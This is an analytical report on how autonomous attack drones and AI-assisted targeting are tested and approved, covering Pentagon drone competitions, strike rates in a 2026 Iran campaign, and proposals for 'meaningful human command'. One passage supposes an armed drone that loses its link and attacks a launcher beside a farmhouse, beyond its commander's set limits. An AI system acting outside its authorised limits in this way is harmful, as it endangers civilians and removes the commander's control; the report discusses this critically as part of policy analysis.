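### What 20 successes in 20 attempts show

A perfect record sounds like strong evidence, but a fairly unreliable system can also produce one. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, testers set the chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

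(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A drone that fails about 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. Statisticians call 14% the one-sided upper bound at 95% confidence. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but 20 successes are not enough to distinguish a drone that almost never fails from one that fails in one attempt out of eight.

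With only three attempts, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63%, so Swarm Aero's perfect score is compatible with a system that misses more often than it hits. Testers need 59 attempts without a failure to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. In a small test, a single failure raises the bound noticeably, to about 22% for 19 successes in 20 attempts.

These numbers assume that the attempts are independent and take place in conditions like those the drone will face later. The five hits in Maryland came from one flight against one tank in the same light, with the same software on every drone, so they are closer to one attempt than to five. More attacks on a parked tank in Maryland would reduce the uncertainty about those conditions, but even 299 perfect ones would be almost no evidence of how the drone performs in fog, against decoys or in a crowded street,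 which all need their own tests.

### The Drone Dominance Gauntlets

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is a harder test than any of these demonstrations. The $1.1 billion program aims to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027, and it chooses suppliers through a series of competitions called Gauntlets.

The first took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Soldiers flew drones to stationary targets up to 10 km away and into buildings. Accounts disagree about jamming. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that radio-controlled competitors lost control in contested conditions, while Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* says the distance test took place "in a non-jamming environment". Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* suggests a possible explanation,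 that the pine trees unintentionally weakened the radio links.

The winner, Skycutter, scored 99.3 out of 100 with a drone that trailed a fibre-optic cable. The cable carried the pilot's commands and the video, so a jammer had no radio link to attack. Because this solution kept a human pilot connected, the score is not evidence for autonomy. Travis Metz, who manages the programme, told the Senate that the ranking was a "snapshot" of performance in these missions and not a list of the best drones, Tech Times reports.

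#### How the second Gauntlet worked

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to companies, set out a much tougher design for the second round. Companies would not know the full scenarios beforehand. Soldiers would fly the drones after about three days of training, and companies should not expect to talk to the soldiers during the missions. This design removes rehearsal and expert pilots, two of the main advantages of a staged demonstration.

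Forty-nine companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying round in Michigan in June, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The companies' own pilots flew the drones in that round. Terrill (2026) reports in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* that nineteen companies advanced. Each then had to deliver 120 drones in about five weeks, because the Pentagon wanted to know whether each company could manufacture them.

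The final followed in August at Fort Carson, Colorado. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes two missions, one against targets 15 km away and the other at close quarters, with part of each run repeated after dark. In separate lanes, the organisers exposed the drones to electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons.

#### What the results show

Soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone designs, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Officials said that all 11 designs in the long-distance mission reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 km.

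The improvement is probably real, but those two figures may exaggerate it. If the 24% counts individual flights, it isn't comparable with a count of designs, because a design can "make it" to 15 km if only one of its drones gets there. If each drone had a 24% chance, at least one out of 20 would arrive more than 99% of the time. The qualifying round had also set a minimum range of 10 km for this mission, so it should already have eliminated designs that could not fly that far.

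The event was large enough to produce much better figures, with each design flying about 81 sorties on average. A design that never failed in 81 comparable attempts would have an upper bound of 3.6% on its failure rate, compared with 14% after 20. But the Pentagon published rankings instead of success rates, and S2MARTS had announced in advance that it would not share the scoring method. Perennial Autonomy won the long-distance mission and Neros the close-quarters one, but outsiders don't know whether the winners hit 60% of their targets or 95%.

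Auterion also entered the long-distance mission and finished outside the top five. The ranking also covered soldiers' opinions, production and supply chains, so the result does not show that its guidance failed. A successful demonstration is therefore a poor predictor of how a company will place in a broader test.

#### How much autonomy it tested

The second Gauntlet tested autonomy only indirectly. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, the programme did not require automated target recognition, autonomous behaviour or control of several drones by one person, but these were possible advantages. S2MARTS expected drones with such features to do better than hand-flown ones, because judges would give weight to speed, accuracy and the operator's mental load. Companies could request a separate slot to demonstrate features that the standard test missed.

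Neros describes its winning drone as able to "fly itself to an operator-selected target", according to Terrill (2026) in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. This describes terminal guidance, while Perennial Autonomy makes the vaguer claim that its system delivered "precise, autonomous engagement". Neither statement includes the number of sorties that used the autonomous functions or a comparison with hand-flown sorties. The results are therefore good evidence that soldiers can use these drones after a few days' training, but only weak evidence of what the software can do without a soldier's help.

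Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who spoke for the programme's testers, acknowledged that US rules on radio emissions limit realistic jamming tests, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The published criteria include strike accuracy but no separate measure of attacks on the wrong object, an omission that matters most where civilians are present.

The programme has continued to raise its demands. On 13 November 2026 it tested reusable bomber drones from eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. One American company had built its prototype in two and a half weeks. S2MARTS describes a third main phase with unscripted scenarios on a longer-lasting test range that may include satellite-navigation jamming and defences against drones.

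### Replicator and the failed boat trials

A company can stage a convincing demonstration with a handful of carefully maintained craft and still be unable to supply a thousand. The Pentagon encountered this problem with Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 with the aim of fielding several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The first contracts, in May 2024, covered aerial drones, uncrewed boats and defences against drones. By the August 2025 deadline, the department had fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some systems were unreliable and others cost too much or took too long to build.

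Production problems have also slowed Drone Dominance. By early June 2026, Neros had shipped all 2,400 drones in its first order, while the nine other companies with orders had shipped about 560 in total, according to Tech Times. The delivery test in the second Gauntlet was a reasonable response to this problem.

Trials of autonomous boats in 2025 exposed faults that a polished demonstration would have hidden. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, and the support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software.

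In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software had stopped in the water during another Navy test. The reports show the kind of fault that appears when engineers combine one company's craft with another's software, but they don't provide a failure rate for small drone aircraft because the tests involved boats.

### Why armed forces hold demonstrations anyway

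Anduril told the Journal in response that companies test to find failures. This is self-serving but largely right. The collision off California damaged boats with nobody on board, and engineers could look for the cause afterwards. The Swarm Forge drones proposed white pickups as targets in a trial where commanders could refuse. If a force keeps soldiers away from its equipment until the equipment is perfect, it will discover some of these faults in combat.

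Commanders also learn from handling the equipment and from facing it. In a ten-day exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, a US armoured company trained against a force that included Ukrainian drone crews, according to TechRadar's *'A masterclass in sensor-to-shooter kill chain management'*. The company lost tanks and other armoured vehicles in the simulated fighting. Its soldiers studied their own movements from the air and changed the routines that gave them away. The company's commander, Captain Allan Watson, concluded that drones could locate his forces, but that the other side still needed people on the ground to exploit what the drones had found.

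Other exercises have become somewhat more systematic. Project Flytrap in Lithuania involved nearly 1,000 people, with opposing forces, jamming and sometimes tens of drones at once. According to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026), the US Army used the exercise to apply common testing standards for the first time, to more than 20 systems. Such standards make results from different exercises easier to compare if they are published.

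A demonstration can also help an army decide how to organise its units. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire event in November 2026 that combined coordinated drone strikes with ground vehicles and existing missile systems, as the Army considered options for future formations. Officers can learn much about how such a unit might fit together without knowing each drone's exact failure rate, but they need that rate before deciding how many drones to send or whether to let one attack unsupervised.

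Exercises can make equipment look easier to use than it is. At Camp Blanding in autumn 2026, the Florida National Guard combined eight video feeds and position reports from about 82 devices into one picture. According to ExecutiveGov, a lieutenant involved said that specialists dedicated to each system had kept the picture intact and fixed problems quickly. Commanders learned that the feeds and reports could be combined, but a unit without those specialists might not be able to do the same.

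According to McElroy, Meier argues that his company proves its systems in combat before offering them to governments. Combat provides real jamming and a real enemy, which a demonstration in a Maryland field cannot. But combat is a poor place to measure failure rates, because crews under fire do not record every missed attempt, and often nobody can tell what a lost drone was about to do.

### What a more informative test would report

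Testers should first publish the number of attempts, set before the first flight and including any they abandon. They should then report the results separately for each condition, such as day and night or with and without jamming. In a hypothetical example, a drone hits its target in 92 of 100 attempts without jamming and 61 of 100 with it. A commander could calculate from these separate results, but not from the overall rate of 76.5%, that a unit facing jamming needs about 1.6 drones per hit.

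Testers should also record every time a person corrects the drone, confirms a target or takes over, because otherwise readers cannot tell how much of the performance came from the software. For example, if pilots intervened in 30 of the 61 successful attacks under jamming, the drone succeeded by itself in only 31.

Testers need a separate sample of harmless objects to measure the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of a drone searching among 1,000 objects, that rate had to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be right. To show this at 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 harmless objects without a false alarm. An unarmed drone can collect that evidence by flying over ordinary towns and farms, but the sample must include varied objects, not repeated pictures of the same car park.

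Large tests need not be too expensive, even for cheap drones. S2MARTS set the price of a long-range drone at $4,500, so even if every attempt destroyed one, the 299 attempts needed for a 1% bound would use up about $1.35 million worth of aircraft. That is less than 4% of the price of the planned order for the winner, which was 8,000 drones, or $36 million before munitions. Many attempts also need not destroy a drone. In the first Gauntlet, for example, the 10 km flights ended in a net.

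A better objection is that the system changes quickly. Burkardt said requirements changed about every 45 days and that the programme was happy to accept a "60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. The company may have replaced the software by the time testers finish 299 attempts. Testers can partly address this by reporting publicly which version they tested and repeating a fixed set of missions after each update, especially those with civilian vehicles. Without the repeat tests, a force would be relying on results from software it no longer uses.

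The opponent in the test should be free to change its tactics. A company that knows which jammer and decoys it will face can prepare for exactly those. An independent team with its own budget for paint, nets and inflatable tanks would produce less flattering results. The team would need to record how long it took to find a trick that worked, because the drone's hit rate may last only until a real enemy finds the same trick.

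## How faster decisions change command

Faster software shortens only the steps it performs, and the rest of an attack takes as long as before. In an invented example, a staff needs 40 minutes to identify a target, 15 to choose how to attack it and 5 to get a commander's approval, and the aircraft then needs 10 minutes to fly there. Software then makes the first two steps ten times faster.

| Step | Before | Share | With software | Share |
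|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | 40 min | 57% | 4 min | 20% |
| Choosing an option | 15 min | 21% | 1.5 min | 7% |
| Approval | 5 min | 7% | 5 min | 24% |
| Flight | 10 min | 14% | 10 min | 49% |
| Total | 70 min | | 20.5 min | |

The whole cycle is 3.4 times faster. Approval now takes up 24% of it, up from 7%, although the commander works exactly as before. When the cycle lasted 70 minutes, nobody had much to gain by hurrying the commander. To save another five minutes now, the force could make the software ten times faster again, which would save 4.95 minutes but might take years of engineering, or drop the approval, which would save 5 minutes and require only an order.

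Flight now takes the largest share of the total time, but small drones can shorten the flight too. If an armed drone is already circling one minute from the target, the total drops to 11.5 minutes, and approval makes up 43% of it.

The commander can also become a bottleneck. Before the software, the staff sent up a proposal every 55 minutes, so a commander who needed five minutes for each could have handled proposals from 11 staffs. With the software, one staff sends a proposal every 5.5 minutes and keeps the commander busy 91% of the time. If a second staff joins, proposals arrive faster than the commander can review them. After an hour, about ten proposals are waiting, and the next attack takes about 70 minutes from start to finish, as long as it did without the software.

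### Project Convergence

The US Army has claimed much larger time reductions than those in the example. Most of the claims come from Project Convergence, a series of experiments that began in 2020 on passing target data from sensors to weapons. That year General Mike Murray, who headed Army Futures Command, said that Army experiments had cut the time from detecting a target to opening fire to "less than 20 seconds", according to Breaking Defense. Developers at the first Project Convergence event told Fox News of a similar drop, from as much as 20 minutes to 20 seconds in some cases.

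The first event was small and carefully prepared. The September demonstrations used two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. The U.S. Army's *The most important thing the Army is doing* reports that set-up, testing and data collection took six weeks and brought more than 900 people to the test site in Arizona. Fox News reports that software engineers monitored the code carrying the targeting data.

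Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of the same command, gave a clearer baseline at an event recorded in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. He said soldiers at the Army's National Training Center took about 14 minutes on average from seeing the opposing force to landing shells on it. After the 2021 experiment, the time was "down to seconds". More than 300 analysts and data collectors worked on that experiment, but the Army was measuring its own project, since the four agencies at the core of the team were all Army agencies.

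The comparison probably exaggerates the gain. The 14 minutes is an average from training battles, while the time in seconds comes from an experiment that the Army had prepared for months. The two measurements may also end at different points. A shell fired at long range can take more than a minute to land, so the time in seconds probably ends when the message reaches the gun or when the gun fires.

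Nobody separated AI's contribution to the speedup from that of better networks and simpler rules. In 2024 Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, claimed that data was reaching weapons crews faster by "two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that he partly credited a decision to classify less information as secret, which let soldiers send it to allies without a person checking each transfer. The Army had also replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board, which, like the change in classification, does not require AI.

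The same article describes Russian artillery crews who can fire on a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it. They do this with reconnaissance drones and two years of practice, without an advanced targeting network. Project Convergence is therefore good evidence that a force can pass data in seconds, but it doesn't show how much AI can shorten the remaining time.

### Strike rates in the war with Iran

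The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, became the main example of fast AI-supported targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, has published running totals in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The 48-hour figure comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and the four-day figure from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), both citing the US military. The totals are rounded, so the daily averages are approximate.

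| Period | US targets struck by the end of it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second day | 1,250 | 250 |
| Days 3–4 | 2,000 | 375 |
| Days 5–13 | 6,000 | 440 |
| Days 14–29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000 | 220 |

The strike rate fell by about three quarters on the second day, although the staff still had the same software. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces spent the first day working through CENTCOM's long-standing target list. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving scarce long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It rose again from about day 7, once the destruction of Iran's air defences let aircraft fly close enough to drop bombs costing less than $100,000. After day 10, maintenance and crew rest limited the rate, and the time needed to identify and check new targets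 probably did too.

The first day is weak evidence of fast decisions, because staff had chosen many of the targets long before the war. AI may have helped to build or update the list. But the same command already had Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and planning system, when it fought the Houthis in Yemen in 2025, and Airwars calculates that it averaged just under 20 targets a day there. The pace clearly depended a great deal on the size of the force and its orders.

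The "dynamic" targets, which appeared during the campaign, are better evidence. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 of them among the 13,000, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day that staff could not have prepared to attack in advance. LatestLY quotes Caine as saying that forces "immediately addressed" them, but he didn't give an average time or a figure from an earlier war for comparison.

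*AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Such a process may be only one step in a longer cycle, and in the invented example, making two steps ten times faster made the whole cycle only 3.4 times faster. CENTCOM's spokesman described a more limited role to Bloomberg, saying that AI does the first screening of incoming data, which frees analysts to verify it, and that people choose the targets (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

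No published figure shows how much of the strike rate was due to AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that credits AI only "in part" for the first day's 1,000 targets, and Airwars calls the exact role of AI unclear. If AI made a large difference, it was probably by increasing the supply of new targets. Airwars cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that, before October 2023, Israel's air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora then let it find targets much faster and for longer.

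Comparisons between wars are also rough because they rely on what each military chose to announce, and because targets, strikes and bombs are different units. Airwars estimated from Israeli statements that Israel hit around 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. An Israeli research institute counted about 600 Israeli strikes in five days, according to Ynetnews' *Why Israel is now striking more targets in Iran than US*. Even before AI-supported targeting, the United States flew roughly 1,300 attack sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003, according to The Economist as summarised by Hvylya. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so sorties can't be compared directly with targets, but these figures show that a large opening attack doesn't need AI.

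### Who approves, and when

A commander who has become a bottleneck can let lower-ranking officers approve attacks. If approval takes five minutes mainly because the request has to go up to a general and back, letting a captain in the same room decide might cut that to one minute. The captain may also know the ground better. But the general may know that diplomats are meeting in the town that evening, or that another unit has soldiers nearby, and the captain has to find this out another way.

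Commanders can also approve a class of attacks in advance. They set an area, a period and a type of target, such as rocket launchers in one forest between midnight and four in the morning, and attacks within those limits need no individual approval. If a staff spends two hours on these rules and they cover 60 attacks, that averages two minutes of thought per attack, without delaying any drone. But the commander has approved all 60 attacks without seeing any of the targets. The rules would permit an attack on a launcher parked beside a clinic unless somebody had thought of clinics beforehand. A short period helps because the area has less time to change.

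The volume of proposals makes both changes more attractive. Small Wars Journal's *No One's Coming to Do it for Us* (2026) reports that General Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, spoke of thousands of targeting packages produced and assessed in seconds, more than people can handle alone. He was speaking in a film about African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco.

Better networks can also move decisions up the ranks. A general who once waited for a radio report can now watch the same video as the lieutenant and may be tempted to decide for him. There are good reasons to do so. Defense One quotes Vice Admiral Michael Boyle warning that units with separate plans "may end up double targeting or triple targeting". With a shared picture, one headquarters can save missiles by choosing a single unit to fire. Political leaders may also want to approve attacks near a border themselves.

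When the cycle is faster, this involvement lengthens it by a larger proportion. In the example, a ten-minute call to a senior leader would have lengthened the old 70-minute cycle by 14%, but lengthens the new one by 49%. Subordinates will therefore have a stronger reason to avoid the call. A force could sensibly delegate routine attacks and keep the sensitive ones for senior leaders, but someone would then have to decide which attacks are sensitive, quickly enough to be useful.

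### Mission command

Western armies already have a theory of delegation, called mission command. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the risk they may take, and they work out the rest. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO has made it its overarching command philosophy, though armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

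The central idea is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use as their model, expects subordinates to show "disciplined initiative" by acting within that intent when the situation changes, without waiting for new orders. This depends on the commander trusting the subordinates' competence, and on the subordinates trusting the commander to support them if a reasonable decision goes wrong.

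Setting a drone's rules in advance resembles mission command because both replace approval of each action with prior limits. The resemblance weakens when circumstances change. Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to destroy a bridge so that an enemy column cannot cross. The lieutenant arrives to find that the column has surrendered and refugees are using the bridge. She leaves it standing because destroying it would no longer serve the purpose. A drone given the bridge's coordinates and permission to attack would destroy the bridge, unless its developers or operators had foreseen this situation and its software could recognise it.

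When a commander delegates to a captain, the captain's judgement replaces the commander's, but a drone may have no judgement of its own to apply during an attack. Much of the judgement happens earlier, when the commander sets the drone's rules.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The revised US targeting doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting, which describes present systems as ones in which a human initiates actions and predicts systems in which AI initiates them. That change would move people from being in the loop to being on it. According to the report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved the revision without announcing it, and Bloomberg reviewed the document.

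One sentence in the chapter goes further, saying that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The expected benefits are less time between detecting a target and striking it, and a faster pace of operations. The chapter also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg found no such guidelines in the revision. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever tools they use.

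A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the statement depends on which decisions count as critical. If the Pentagon treated the choice of area, time period and target type as the critical decision, the statement would remain true even if nobody approved individual attacks.

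The revision is best read as a statement of direction. It does not authorise any particular weapon, because a separate directive governs those. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account of the revision. There is stronger evidence that officers feel pressure to move from in the loop to on the loop than that they have done so. Small Wars Journal comments that as cycles shrink from hours to seconds, the "human-on-the-loop" model begins to look like a placeholder, though it notes that nobody said this in the African Lion film.

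### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September did not yet exist in early December 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Until then, a small team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, is doing the preparatory work.

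Accounts differ on whether a new unified combatant command needs statutory authorisation. Vincent writes that it does. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president may set one up under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. A Senate committee's defence bill contains a rival plan for a robotic command with more limited purchasing powers.

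The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to bring the armed services and industry together to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Despite the command's name, its published plans have little to do with who approves an attack. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth says that Ukraine's lesson is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and he wants decisions about money to move closer to front-line units. This would speed up the much slower cycle in which soldiers find a fault, engineers fix it and a factory ships the new version. Speeding up that cycle may well matter more than saving a few minutes in each attack, because software that an enemy has learned to deceive will make fast mistakes until somebody updates it.

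### The argument over speed

The case for faster decisions is strongest when a target could move or a threat could strike before forces respond. Murray argued in 2020 that taking tens of minutes to hit a target was probably acceptable against an enemy like Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. According to Defense One, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, then deputy commander of Army Futures Command, argued in 2024 that US forces have to destroy launchers before they fire because potential opponents have too many missiles to shoot down one by one.

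Speed can also protect people without anyone firing a weapon. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it takes warnings of Iranian threats to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. If a warning is false, the crew usually only has to take a detour, so there is much less reason to insist that a person check it first.

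Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, objects that a faster cycle helps only if the staff has understood the situation, which Boyd called orientation. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

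Suppose 2% of the entries on a target list are out of date, and staff need three days to assess the results of attacks and discover this. A force that attacks 100 targets a day will hit six wrong sites before the first correction. A force that attacks 1,000 a day will hit 60, even though the share of errors is the same. To limit the harm to six wrong sites, the faster force would also have to assess its attacks ten times faster.

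Something like this may have happened on the first day of the Iran war, when a strike hit a girls' school beside a naval base in Minab. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry's findings, so AI's role is unproven. If the intelligence was outdated, the mistake probably began before any software sped up the attack, and haste left less chance of catching it.

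Slower or older methods do not prevent such disasters. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, with no AI involved. Investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could help by automatically checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might take seconds, so a force could add it without losing much speed. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features.

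A force can understand each target correctly and still misjudge the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers, and few ships were using the Strait of Hormuz.

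Speed may still have helped the US militarily. Caine said that US forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences by April. A slower campaign might have lost more aircraft. Cooper maintains that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days. But attacking targets quickly did not by itself make Iran's government give up. To judge whether more attacks will, leaders need to understand politics in Tehran, which faster targeting doesn't help them do.

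Faster decisions also do not speed up other parts of a war. Faster approvals would not have rested the air crews or built more long-range missiles, and would have used up the existing stock sooner. Voters also respond slowly, and O'Connor reports that Trump and his vice president acknowledged the war as a likely factor in their party's election defeats on 3 November. The legal process can be slower still. Although staff could process a target in minutes, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab nine months later.

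### From "meaningful human control" to "meaningful human command"

Many diplomats and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Hepworth and colleagues take this to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They propose replacing it with "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent. Devitt introduced that term in 2023 for a different scheme, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 version builds on mission command.

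Those who favor command over direct control give three main reasons. First, direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. In the timing example, dropping the approval of each attack would cut the cycle from 20.5 minutes to 15.5. Second, direct control often needs a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam. Third, armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander who sends out a machine can answer for it much as they would for a unit.

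The reasons are serious, and the point about jamming is hard to dispute. The label "command" need not mean less human judgement, since a commander who spends an hour choosing a small, empty area may exercise more judgement than an operator who has a few seconds to press a button.

Hepworth and colleagues test their idea with a story about an unarmed ground vehicle, with capabilities they say are fictional, that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

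The story is persuasive because the detour hurts nobody and the commander can accept it afterwards. The same logic is much more troubling when applied to an armed drone. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher in a wood and tells it to report before attacking anything outside. It finds the launcher beside a farmhouse, 200 metres beyond the edge of the wood. Its link then fails, so no person can set a new limit, and it attacks because destroying the launcher was the purpose of the mission. The commander can still approve or condemn the attack afterwards, but by then the people in the farmhouse may be dead.

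In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker judged four principles of mission command, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, to be only partly applicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues upgrade all four to "yes", some with qualifications, based largely on the story. Because they wrote the story, including the vehicle's good judgement, it can show that their idea is coherent, but not that a real machine would interpret an order as the fictional one does.

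They concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines, but argue that a commander's well-founded confidence in the machine can be enough. For a vehicle on a known road, extensive testing might justify that confidence. It is harder to justify for attacks, because their approach uses constraints to shape the machine's choices and doesn't try to predict them. They say prediction may not always be possible. A commander would then be answerable for actions that nobody had predicted. That can also happen with human subordinates, but they can explain themselves, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial.

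A force could keep much of the proposal but change the rule for lost links. A drone that cannot reach its commander could continue a search or an evacuation on its own initiative, but could attack only targets that the existing order clearly covered. The force would miss some targets as a result, mostly under heavy jamming, when it most wants drones that can act alone.

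## Human judgement when time is short

A drone that attacks only what its order clearly covers is no safer than that order. Somebody must have examined the target or the area well enough to know that attacking it would be right. An approval does not prove that anybody did so, especially if the person who gave it had only a few seconds.

### What a real review requires

Reviewers need enough time to look at the evidence and form their own view. They also need information that did not come from the software. If the screen shows a vehicle in a yellow box labelled "launcher" and the reviewer has nothing else to consult, they can only judge whether the label looks plausible. A picture from a different sensor, or a call to a nearby unit, could show that the label is wrong.

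It also helps reviewers to know how the software tends to fail. An officer who had heard about the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial would check a pickup more carefully and could spend less time on a tank. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and they must not be penalised for using it. If officers have to justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, or if a commander ranks them by how many attacks they clear, they will learn to approve doubtful cases.

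The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a scene in which much of this is missing. At 2.47 am, a commander receives a proposed target from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence team has studied activity around the target for 16 hours, but the commander has never met anyone on the team. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the Australian or the allied standard applies, puts one question to the allied intelligence staff, and approves the strike.

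The strike goes well, but the article describes the commander as lucky, because published Australian doctrine offered no procedure for the situation and the commander had to invent one. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

### How a queue shortens reviews

Suppose one reviewer spends an average of four minutes on each proposal and can handle 15 an hour. If 12 arrive each hour, the reviewer has a fifth of the time to spare, but long waits can still occur because proposals arrive irregularly. Three may come within a minute, followed by none for a quarter of an hour, and the reviewer can't use that quiet time to work on proposals that haven't arrived.

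The standard model of this situation is called M/M/1. It assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals, and review times that vary randomly around their average. If λ proposals arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average wait before a review begins is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

With 12 proposals an hour, the wait is 12 / (15 × 3) = 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes. With 14, it is 14 / (15 × 1) = 0.93 hours, or 56 minutes, so a sixth more proposals makes the wait three and a half times as long. At 15, the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and the queue grows without limit. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply as arrivals approached 15 an hour.

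A long wait also makes the review worse, because after 56 minutes in the queue the picture is about an hour old. The reviewer can ask for a new one, which lengthens the queue further, or approve an attack based on what was there an hour ago.

A force has several ways to shorten the wait, and they differ in how much judgement they cost.

| Change, with 14 proposals an hour | Average wait | Cost in judgement |
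|---|---|---|
| None | 56 minutes | Reviewers work from old pictures |
| Add a second reviewer | About 1 minute | Little, if both know the area and the rules equally well |
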